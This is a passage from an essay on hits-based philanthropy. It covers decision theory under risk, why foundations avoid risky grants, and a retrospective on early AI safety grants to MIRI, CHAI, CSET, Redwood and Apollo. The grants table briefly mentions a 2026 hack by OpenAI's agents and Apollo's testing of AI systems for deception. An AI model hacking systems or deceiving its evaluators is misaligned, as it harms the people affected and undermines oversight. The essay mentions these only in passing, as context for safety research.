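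This works only if the grants are independent. Suppose instead that they all depend on the same view of how AI will develop, for example that the first dangerous systems will closely resemble today's language models. If the view is right, each grant has a 20% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. If the view has a 50% chance of being right, each grant still has a 10% chance of success, and the portfolio should prevent 25,000 deaths on average, as before. But the chance of no hit rises from 0.5% to 50%, and a thousand more grants based on the same view would not reduce it.

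A risk-neutral donor has no reason to mind if its grants share assumptions and could fail together, because their expected value is the same. A cautious donor should make some grants that would succeed if its main view is wrong, even if their expected value is slightly lower. Other people's work is also a weaker reason to be neutral about risk when it relies on the same assumptions, because the donor's grants may fail at the same time as everyone else's.

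### Buchak's alternative

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory accounts for caution without assuming that further gains matter less. A person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. For a risk-neutral person, the weight is the probability of getting at least that improvement, while a cautious person uses a lower weight, such as that probability squared. With the squared probability, the risky grant is worth 0.1² × 5,000 = 50 deaths prevented, compared with 500 for the safe one.

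Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates Buchak's theory with a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50. Yet choosing the first seems reasonable, and under Buchak's theory it is reasonable for anyone even slightly cautious.

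Counting other people's work doesn't remove this kind of caution. If others are certain to prevent 1,000,000 deaths, the totals are 1,000,500 with the safe grant and 1,000,050 with the risky one, so the gap is still 450. Spreading money across many risky grants helps more. To a donor who squares probabilities, 50 independent risky grants are worth as much as preventing about 19,100 deaths for certain, compared with 25,000 for 50 safe grants. That donor should prefer the risky portfolio if its successes are at least 31% larger than in the example, whereas a single risky grant would need a success ten times as large. Since hits-based funders hope to find projects many times better than the safe alternative, a large funder this cautious still has good reasons to back long shots.

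Buchak also disagrees with Snowden about choosing for others. According to Pettigrew, she thinks that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew considers this too strict, because it would rule out a risk that only one person in a million would refuse, but he agrees that cautious people deserve extra weight. For example, he thinks a climber leading a roped group of eight should turn back if five want to risk a dangerous stretch and three do not. Buchak (2026) has since argued that taking risks for others is closely tied to the problem of sharing benefits and burdens among people.

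Pettigrew applies the extra weight only when a choice could seriously harm someone. It is unclear whether a failed grant counts as serious harm. The grant itself hurts nobody, but the safe grant would have saved 500 people who now die.

### Wanting to make a difference

Some donors are cautious because they dislike the thought that their money might achieve nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this attitude is not purely benevolent, because it can lead donors to choose what is worse for the world.

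In a simplified version of one of their examples, the world without the donor will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Project A adds 10 either way. Project B adds nothing if the coin lands heads and 21 if it lands tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World without the donor | 10 | 0 |
| World with project A | 20 | 10 |
| World with project B | 10 | 21 |

With A, the world has an even chance of ending up at 20 or 10. With B, it has an even chance of ending up at 21 or 10, which is better. But B has a 50% chance of making no difference, so a donor who strongly dislikes that possibility will choose A.

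Two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. If both donors take the risk, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. If both play safe to avoid personal failure, they still save four lives but do some harm, which is a worse result.

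The four philosophers find the same problem with ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. Two donors who each avoid a project with unknown odds can together give up a guaranteed better result. The philosophers do not conclude that wanting to make a difference is always wrong, since a donor may reasonably want a meaningful life. That justification is weaker for a foundation's staff, who give away someone else's money for other people's benefit.

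### Caution about extinction

Caution about the world as a whole can make long shots against a catastrophe more attractive. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce a total of 1,000,000 to zero. A grant that lowers its probability by one in 10,000 has the same expected value as a grant that is sure to add 100. On the square-root scale, however, the first grant adds 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.10, while the second adds only about 0.05. A cautious donor could therefore reasonably choose the first grant even if its expected value were somewhat lower.

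Pettigrew shows that the same caution can have the opposite effect if extinction is not the worst outcome. In his model, humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a very long, happy future and a one in 10 million chance of an equally long future of misery. A donation that makes extinction less likely raises both chances by the same proportion. A risk-neutral donor should make the donation, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

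A moderately cautious donor might raise each probability to the power of 1.5. In Pettigrew's model, the miserable future then gets about five times as much weight as the happy one. By this reasoning, the donor should support a peaceful end to humanity. Many people would take this as proof that the assumptions are flawed, and Pettigrew does not say which conclusion to draw. The result depends heavily on his guesses about the two long futures, so it is a weak guide to giving. But it shows that "be cautious" is incomplete advice until a donor decides which outcome is worst.

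Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies several kinds of caution to actual causes and compares the results. The table shows some of these results as powers of ten, so a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The two projects against existential risk are hypothetical, and their effects last for at least 10,000 years.

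| Project | Neutral | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project goes from best to worst when the donor is averse to making no difference, partly because the model includes a chance that it backfires. Even mild caution rules out both existential-risk projects. A neutral donor would give up saving ten people for certain in return for a 1% chance of saving 1,000. A donor who required at least a 3% chance to make that trade would fund neither. A donor who squared probabilities would be much stricter, requiring a 10% chance.

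Caution also changes the ranking within a cause. A campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success had roughly the same expected value as malaria nets, but low to moderate aversion to making no difference cut its relative value by at least half. The direction of these changes is more informative than the scores, because many of the inputs are guesses and the model leaves out diversification, which would make risky projects look better to a cautious donor.

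### Very small chances of enormous gains

A donor can be risk-neutral about a 10% chance of success and still doubt that the same reasoning works for a one-in-a-billion chance. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if the demand is refused. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

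Five years before his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a donor should pull a rough estimate towards a prior, which is what the donor would expect before seeing the estimate. The website BeerAdvocate did this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with only three reviews, all five-star, scored 3.97, while one with 100 five-star reviews scored 4.88.

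For charities, Karnofsky proposed averaging the prior and the estimate, with more weight on whichever is more precise. This is the GiveWell model described earlier, which shrinks an estimate of 10 to about 0.1 when its error is as large as the estimate. If the error were only a tenth as large, the best guess would be 5. A claim of 1,000 with an equally large error shrinks to 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by making a bigger threat. Assuming instead that the claim is 99.99% likely to be false is a much weaker defence, since a claim of 1 million would still be worth 100.

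Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but objected that the bell curve is the wrong prior for cases like the mugging. This matters for hits-based giving because, as Todd argued, rough estimates need a much smaller discount if projects' true values are lognormally distributed. Ord also pointed out that Karnofsky's argument is about how to calculate expected value and leaves open whether to maximise it.

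Karnofsky concluded in 2011 that GiveWell should generally prefer strong evidence to large but shaky estimates, which seems to conflict with his 2016 essay. The two are compatible if a grantmaker's deep knowledge of a field makes the estimates more precise. If that knowledge adds little, the 2011 argument counts against hits-based giving.

Better estimates do not remove the problem entirely. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. The person accepts 50,000 swaps, is left with less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

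Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risk must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- It is reckless, and prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any sure gain.
- It is timid, and sometimes refuses any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

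Expected value theory is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Buchak's theory is reckless under the same condition, because squaring a tiny probability only increases the prize needed to justify the gamble.

Timidity has strange results too. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. An improved version would save 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where the original would have succeeded, and 999 in the other 1%. The improvement seems well worth making. Suppose each further improvement again multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one. After 1,000 improvements, the project has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid donor might still prefer the original project, and so must reject at least one of the improvements.

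Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. For example, someone who rejects it may have to accept that the best choice today depends on events in ancient Egypt, which nobody can change.

The philosopher Bradley Monton takes the opposite view and would ignore very small chances. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The simple version fails because almost any outcome can be divided into many unlikely ones. For example, an even chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different lives, each unlikely enough to be ignored. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ignoring only the very best and worst outcomes, except to break ties, but this version is still timid.

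### Where AI safety grants fall

If a grantmaker estimates that each of 50 grants has a 10% chance of success, about five should succeed, and none or 20 would suggest poor judgment. No realistic track record can distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion, although the first is worth 1,000 times as much. Donors can also make at least one success more likely than not by placing seven independent 10% bets, but they would need nearly 700 million bets at one in a billion.

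The odds that an AI safety grant succeeds depend on what counts as success. A grant may well have a 10% chance of producing useful research or training a good researcher, but its chance of deciding whether a catastrophe happens is far smaller. Suppose the field spends $10 billion and lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. If every dollar contributes equally, a $1 million grant lowers the chance by one in a million. Since about 8 billion people are alive, the grant prevents 8,000 deaths in expectation, compared with about 200 for the same money spent on well-studied health programmes.

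The grant would still match those programmes if it lowered the chance by only one in 40 million. At one in a billion, it would prevent eight deaths in expectation, and a donor would prefer it only if they counted the lives of future generations. The case for AI safety therefore doesn't depend on a bet as extreme as Pascal's mugging. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) similarly argues that it is hard to reject mainstream work on the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

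Ignoring small chances also makes the decision depend too much on the size of the donation. In the same example, a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by one in a billion. A donor who ignored anything below one in 100 million would refuse to give $1,000, although 1,000 such donations would do as much good as the $1 million grant. It makes more sense to apply the rule to the field's combined effect, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Even then, there is about a 99% chance that the $10 billion makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and spreading the money across AI safety grants cannot remove that risk.

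The estimate of one percentage point matters more than the donor's attitude to risk. If the true figure were a hundredth of that, the $1 million grant would prevent 80 deaths in expectation, fewer than the health programmes would. No trial or track record exists to settle the figure, so a donor who guesses one percentage point should adjust it towards a sceptical prior before comparing the grant with malaria nets.

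## Why do most foundations avoid risk?

In theory, foundations are better placed than almost anyone to back long shots, since they answer to neither customers nor voters. The political theorist Rob Reich defends foundations on this basis in a Boston Review essay quoted in the blog post *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). His "pluralism argument" is that foundations weaken government orthodoxy by letting many donors independently decide which public goods to provide. His "discovery argument" is that foundations can look further ahead than companies or elected officials, and so can take risks on social experiments that neither would routinely try.

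The education historian Diane Ravitch replied to the discovery argument that foundations had once worked the way it describes. *Funding Conventional Wisdom* (Ravitch, 2013) says that education funders used to take chances on new ideas and run pilot projects that spurred governments to act, but that this changed in the early 2000s as the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations became less prominent.

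### How foundations give

Nobody directly measures how much risk foundations take, so the best evidence is the form of their grants. A multiyear, unrestricted grant lets the recipient survive an early failure and change plans. Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020), in *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, found that 57% of grants from the ten years before the pandemic lasted at least two years and 21% were unrestricted, but only 12.4% met both conditions. That is almost exactly the share expected if the two features were unrelated (0.57 × 0.21 = 12%). Multiyear grants are fairly common, but foundations rarely let recipients decide how to spend the money.

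The same researchers surveyed 168 heads of American foundations that give at least $5 million a year. Most (63%) wanted more of their grantees to have unrestricted multi-year grants, but among the foundations that already made such grants, only 17% expected to make more the next year. These grants are an imperfect sign of willingness to take risks, because grantmakers choosing who should get one most often consider how well the foundation knows the organisation. The money may therefore go to the safest recipients.

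Foundations also rarely ask what could go wrong. *Foundations Don’t Know What They’re Risking* (Winkelstein and Whelpton, 2017) reports a survey of 200 funders in which 76% did not ask applicants about risks to their projects. Only 17% set money aside for unexpected problems, although about one project in five needed extra money because of them. A funder might not ask because it is bold or because it funds only what looks safe, but in either case it is not choosing its risks deliberately, as hits-based giving requires.

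### Where the caution comes from

Foundations can be free to take risks without having a reason to take them. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *The Future of Foundation Philanthropy* describes this contradiction in the views of foundation heads, who thought that a lack of accountability let them experiment but that a lack of pressure kept them from trying new things.

The pressure that does exist inside a foundation mostly discourages risk. Grantmakers have to explain a long shot they recommended if it fails, but nobody asks about a good project they turned down. *Open to Experimentation* (Millsap and Chilson, 2021) discusses the same problem in government, where officials face trouble from the press and the public when things go wrong and get little reward for successful innovations. On this view, it is easier for foundations than for governments to reward staff for risky bets that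 pay off.

One reason foundations avoid risk is that their employees often can't spread it across as many grants as the foundation can. Suppose five grantmakers each make ten independent grants with a 10% chance of success. At least one of the foundation's 50 grants will almost certainly succeed, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of the five grantmakers will have no successes. If the foundation treats that as a sign of poor judgment, all five have a reason to choose safer grants.

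Committees add to the problem by favouring proposals that most people find reasonable. The table compares the chances of funding for a conventional proposal that would persuade 80% of well-informed people and an unusual one that would persuade 30%, assuming each person judges independently.

| Proposal | One person decides | Three of five must agree | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 80% | 94% | 33% |
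| Unusual | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |

A majority vote helps the conventional proposal and halves the unusual one's chances, while giving every member a veto leaves the unusual one almost no chance. Most proposals that few informed people like are probably bad, so committees also prevent many mistakes. But they will reject most of the grants Karnofsky considered ideal, much as science funders' peer-review panels tend to penalise risky work.

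Boards often want measurable results. One foundation leader told Buteau and colleagues that trustees sometimes hear a request for unrestricted or multi-year grants as a plan to turn the foundation into a cash machine with no standards. Winkelstein and Whelpton point out that trustees and staff can also mean different things by risk. A trustee with a legal duty to look after the money may see an untested project as a waste, while the grantmaker worries more about failing to achieve anything important.

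Foundations are also afraid of looking foolish. In a survey of 119 foundation heads, 37% hesitated to share information about failures and 34% felt pressure from their boards to withhold it (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says*, 2018). If most foundations hide their failures, the few failures that become public will look unusual, and the next risky grant will be harder to defend.

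The surveys support these explanations only partly. Buteau and colleagues found no common barrier stopping foundations from making more unrestricted multi-year grants. Among 109 heads of foundations that made such grants or were about to, only 21 had met any obstacle, and none of the 21 blamed the board. Most foundations that made no such grants had never considered them a fit for their approach. Habit may therefore matter as much as fear. But a chief executive may not notice the pressures on junior staff. Of 30 grantmakers who had met obstacles, 18 said the obstacle was other people, such as colleagues, donors and trustees.

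Foundations can change their habits under outside pressure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports on a survey of 227 foundation leaders, conducted when many nonprofits were short of cash. The survey found that 42% of foundations had given more unrestricted grants than in previous years, and 28% had given more multi-year grants.

### What makes risk possible

A living donor who accepts failure can protect staff from blame. Trustees managing a dead founder's money may feel less free to do so. One chief executive told Buteau and colleagues that their foundation made no unrestricted multi-year grants because its founder had not envisioned them. Delegated authority lets a specialist fund a proposal that a committee would vote down, and unrestricted multi-year grants give recipients some of the same freedom. Keeping grant decisions separate from public write-ups, as Karnofsky did, also makes it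 easier to take risks.

Open Philanthropy set out to have all of these advantages, and its history is a good test of how long they last once a funder becomes large and well known.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and that by default it would not enter new causes. It said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy, made the decision, and it acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

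The announcement did not list the areas. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters named wild animal welfare, the welfare of shrimp and other invertebrates, and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally).

In the same discussion, Moskovitz said he had come to see energy, attention and political influence as scarcer than money. He also felt responsible for what his grants led to, and had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, a network centred on the forum LessWrong, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). He objected when commenters reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity.

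Some of this is compatible with maximising expected value. If an unpopular grant uses up attention or goodwill that better grants need, a donor should count that against it. But Moskovitz was also refusing to be responsible for work he disliked, and was willing to lose some expected value to avoid it. Even if a foundation's staff are neutral about risk, its donor may not be, because the donor has to accept responsibility for the grants.

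A foundation could try to avoid this by giving the money to regrantors, people outside the foundation who make grants at their own discretion, and letting them take the blame. Moskovitz had once suggested this, but staff convinced him that critics would still hold him responsible. He gave an example from San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because in 2019 he had funded unrelated work by a group that later backed Boudin.

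Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, which could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admit that the episode is one-sided, and Habryka had lost funding, but his explanation is plausible because staff who don't know exactly where a donor's limits are will tend to stay well inside them.

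Good Ventures partly reversed this withdrawal in October 2025, when it became open again to grants on digital minds, and to a wider range of work on right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller subjects.

### Closer donors and a thinner record

The donors had already become more involved before the withdrawal. In Open Philanthropy's 2024 review, Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz would now have a say in some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. This was partly a return to the early days, when staff emailed Tuna to get a grant approved. Berger also regretted not opposing a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an English manor house, as a conference venue. He had seen no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself, and had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would harm the reputations of many people uninvolved in the purchase.

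Open Philanthropy's public record also became less complete. In 2016 Karnofsky wanted to publish the main pros and cons of each decision. In 2024 Moskovitz said he would choose to be "less legible" because people in the effective altruism movement used each explanation to make further attacks. Berger (2025) warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the public grants database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally left out other donors' money, and said the organisation might retire it.

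Still, in the same published review, Berger criticised the organisation for spending too slowly on technical AI safety research in 2024, when it committed about $50 million. He blamed this partly on trouble hiring senior staff and partly on disappointment with earlier grants. Outsiders seldom notice grants that a funder should have made but didn't, so they depend on admissions like this one.

### Political attacks

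In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz said he was anxious about retribution for his national political work, and public attacks followed. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks named Moskovitz as one of its backers, along with Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

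The attacks grew in 2026. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the advocacy group Bull Moose Project, put Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving at the centre of a network working against the Trump administration. About $38 billion of the $43 billion is money donors have pledged but not yet given. The report also counts $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. In July the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) released a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign-linked groups involved in AI advocacy were breaking disclosure laws.

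By September senior officials had joined the campaign against effective altruism. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military (Forlini (2026), *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Forlini describes the campaign as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to regulation. The Washington Examiner raised a narrower issue when it reported that allies of the AI company Anthropic were funding supposedly independent groups that warn about AI (Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). It is fair to ask any funder whether the groups it supports are independent, whatever the motive for asking.

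So far the attacks do not seem to have reduced Coefficient Giving's spending. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported in September 2026 that the funder was on track to give away $2 billion that year. The attacks could still affect which grants it makes, and outsiders cannot see what it turns down.

### Who can correct a foundation?

The conditions that let a foundation take risks also make it hard to correct. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, in Boston Review, notes that Reich himself called foundations "plutocratic". A rich donor can pursue their own idea of the public good, often with tax breaks, and the people affected cannot vote the donor out.

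Hits-based giving makes this worse, because outsiders cannot easily tell bad judgment from bad luck, or check reasoning that the funder has not published. Grantees know more, but they depend on the money. In the survey that Winkelstein and Whelpton describe, 60% of grantees felt comfortable discussing possible problems while applying for a grant, and only 52% did after receiving it. In a field with one dominant funder, such as AI safety, a critic may have nowhere else to apply. The funder could be wrong for decades, and influence public policy during that time, with no one able to stop it.

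Reich's discovery argument is a partial reply. If a foundation only pays for an experiment, voters and governments can still decide whether to adopt the idea more widely, so a bad one should go no further than the pilot. This works well for a new kind of school, but less well for lobbying, which tries to influence the government's decision, or for research with irreversible effects.

Defenders of foundations can also reply that requiring public approval for every grant would defeat the purpose of having foundations, because they would face the same pressures as governments and would probably fund the same things. Even funders who choose to be open can regret it. Moskovitz answered his critics at length in 2024 and then concluded that speaking up at all had been a mistake.

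This is a good reason to let a funder decide without public agreement, but a poor one for saying little afterwards. A foundation could make a grant on one specialist's judgment and still publish, a few years later, what it had expected and what happened. Staff might become slightly more cautious if they knew a review was coming, but much less so than if they had to persuade everyone in advance.

More funders would help too. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* argues that independent foundations can check one another as well as the government. Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed about a great deal, but both wanted AI safety to have more donors. In 2024, donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed, and Berger wrote that it was increasingly wrong to think of the organisation as a single funder. However, many of these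 donors rely on the same grantmakers for advice, so AI safety could gain many new donors while a handful of people still choose most of the grants. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for a new wave of Silicon Valley philanthropy, alongside the OpenAI Foundation.

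## What did the early AI safety grants achieve?

Funders made their first large AI safety grants more than ten years ago, so some results are now visible. The table covers nine of the best-known recipients from 2015 to 2023. Every entry in the fifth column is a judgment, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the money.

| Recipient | Funder, date and sum | Aim | What followed | Likely outcome without the grant | Main objection |
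|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's research competition | Elon Musk, about $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, $1.2 million, 2015 | Bring mainstream academics into AI safety | 37 projects, with 43 papers by 2017 | Musk's money pays for most of the same projects | Some researchers may have relabelled existing work |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Open Philanthropy, $14.6 million in four grants, 2016–2020 | Technical research on AI risk | Main research programme failed by 2020; MIRI turned to policy in 2023 | MIRI survives but stays small | Little research progress |
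| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | Open Philanthropy, $5.6 million, 2016 | Establish AI safety as an academic field | $12 million renewal in 2021 | The same professor works on safety with a smaller team | University theory may be remote from how companies build AI |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Open Philanthropy, about £13 million, 2018 | Research on catastrophic risks | AI governance group left in 2021; Oxford closed the institute in 2024 | The institute continues on a smaller budget | The university could shut it down |
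| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | Open Philanthropy, $55 million, 2019 | Advise governments on technology and security | Funding passed $100 million; staff moved into government | Existing think tanks take up AI more slowly | Security policy may intensify competition over AI |
| MATS, a research training programme | Open Philanthropy, $250,000, 2019 | Prepare software engineers for AI safety careers | Grew from five fellows to cohorts of about 100 | Many fellows find another way into the field | Supplies staff to AI companies |
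| Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy, $9.4 million, 2021 | Technical safety research | Helped investigate a hack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 | Redwood is much smaller or doesn't exist | Scrutiny of AI depends on technology fortunes |
| METR | Open Philanthropy, about $1.5 million to its parent organisation, 2022 | General support for alignment research | Staff working inside Anthropic in 2026 | Companies and governments do more of the testing | Companies set the terms of access |
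| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $2 million, and Manifund's regrantors, $335,000, 2023 | Test AI systems for deception | About 40 staff; assessors at OpenAI in 2026 | Apollo starts later or smaller | Tests can find a danger without removing it |

The early grants produced papers, trained researchers and new organisations. They were meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody has measured whether they did.

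### The research competition

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the competition after its projects had been running for a year and a half. The researchers had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. They were less interested in six projects on policy and strategy. Eight more grants had gone to members of the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway.

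Open Philanthropy paid for only a small part of this. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute, or roughly $148,000 for each extra project. By 2017 it was less sure that the competition would otherwise have turned them all down, since the competition could have funded some of them by making other awards smaller.

Six of the eight projects had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. A project can go well by academic standards without having any effect on the risk from AI, so a 75% success rate can be consistent with hits-based giving. The staff had also become more worried that some proposals only nominally addressed safety and continued research the applicants would have done anyway.

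The prospect of a grant also gave Open Philanthropy some influence over which projects were chosen. Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that probably would not have reached the second round without him. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, thought this involvement was worth the money but was less sure it was worth the time he spent on it.

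The competition may have mattered more as a signal to other funders. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the winners, persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals. The foundation had contacted Russell partly because of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, so the competition deserves only some of the credit.

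### A research bet that failed

Open Philanthropy had unusually strong doubts about MIRI. Before first funding MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review some of MIRI's best recent papers. Most of the papers dealt with abstract problems, such as how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove. With one exception, the reviewers found the work technically demanding but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

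They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, has since produced all the leading AI systems.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but still gave it $500,000. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and the staff were not confident in their own assessment. They also wanted to recognise that MIRI had been one of the first organisations to explain in detail why it might be hard to give an AI system the right goals.

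A year later, a highly regarded machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's newest result. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but the funder increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explained that Open Philanthropy now saw a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The grant was close to Karnofsky's ideal, in that one well-informed enthusiast counted for more than several doubters.

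In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme, most of which it kept private, to find a basis for AI that would be easier to align than ordinary machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He and his colleagues had also concluded that they were moving too slowly for a field with limited time.

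Few organisations admit failure this plainly. But MIRI had published so little of the work that other researchers could not easily find out what had gone wrong, so the field learned less from the failure than it might have.

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile increased its support for MIRI, with grants of $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. It provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI received in 2020. The grants mainly paid for MIRI to grow. MIRI would probably have survived without them, since before the first grant it expected other donors to cover most or all of its budget of about $2 million.

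In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for a halt in TIME that March, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the change and thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

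In 2016 Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's undiplomatic communication as a risk, because it had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety. If MIRI's greatest effect turns out to be on public opinion, the grants will be harder to judge. Like the Pacific Legal Foundation's victory in 1987, that effect will have come from work that its funders did not mainly mean to support. It could also be good or bad, depending on whether a halt to AI development is wise.

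### Institutes at universities

Russell led the new centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would make AI safety a respectable part of computer science and help more researchers work on the subject. The goal was unusual, but the method was fairly conventional, since grants for new academic centres were common in the history of successful fields.

On the grant page, staff gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant supplied only about $1.1 million a year, so the centre would need other donors to reach that level of spending. The forecast was about whether the centre would become established, so it could have come true without any reduction in risk.

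Russell already had about $2.1 million from other funders, including $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. The grant probably allowed the centre to open in 2016, although Russell would have continued working on AI safety either way. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of almost $12 million over five years, more than twice as much per year as the first grant. The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied, but an outside review would be stronger evidence. Some of the centre's early students now have important roles in the field, including Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded the research organisation FAR.AI.

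The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, helped make existential risk an academic subject. Its closure had little to do with the promise of its research. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed it in April 2024. Researchers must follow their university's rules even when their funder sets few conditions.

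Some of what the grant had paid for survived the institute's closure. The institute's AI governance group had left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and other researchers took their work to new organisations. A funder who backs people can still benefit when an institution fails, as long as those people can continue their work elsewhere.

CSET was a much larger bet. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the $55 million as funding to launch a think tank under Jason Matheny, who had previously run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy added $38.9 million in August 2021, and CSET announced that its total funding had passed $100 million. Matheny's experience made the centre less speculative than many smaller grants.

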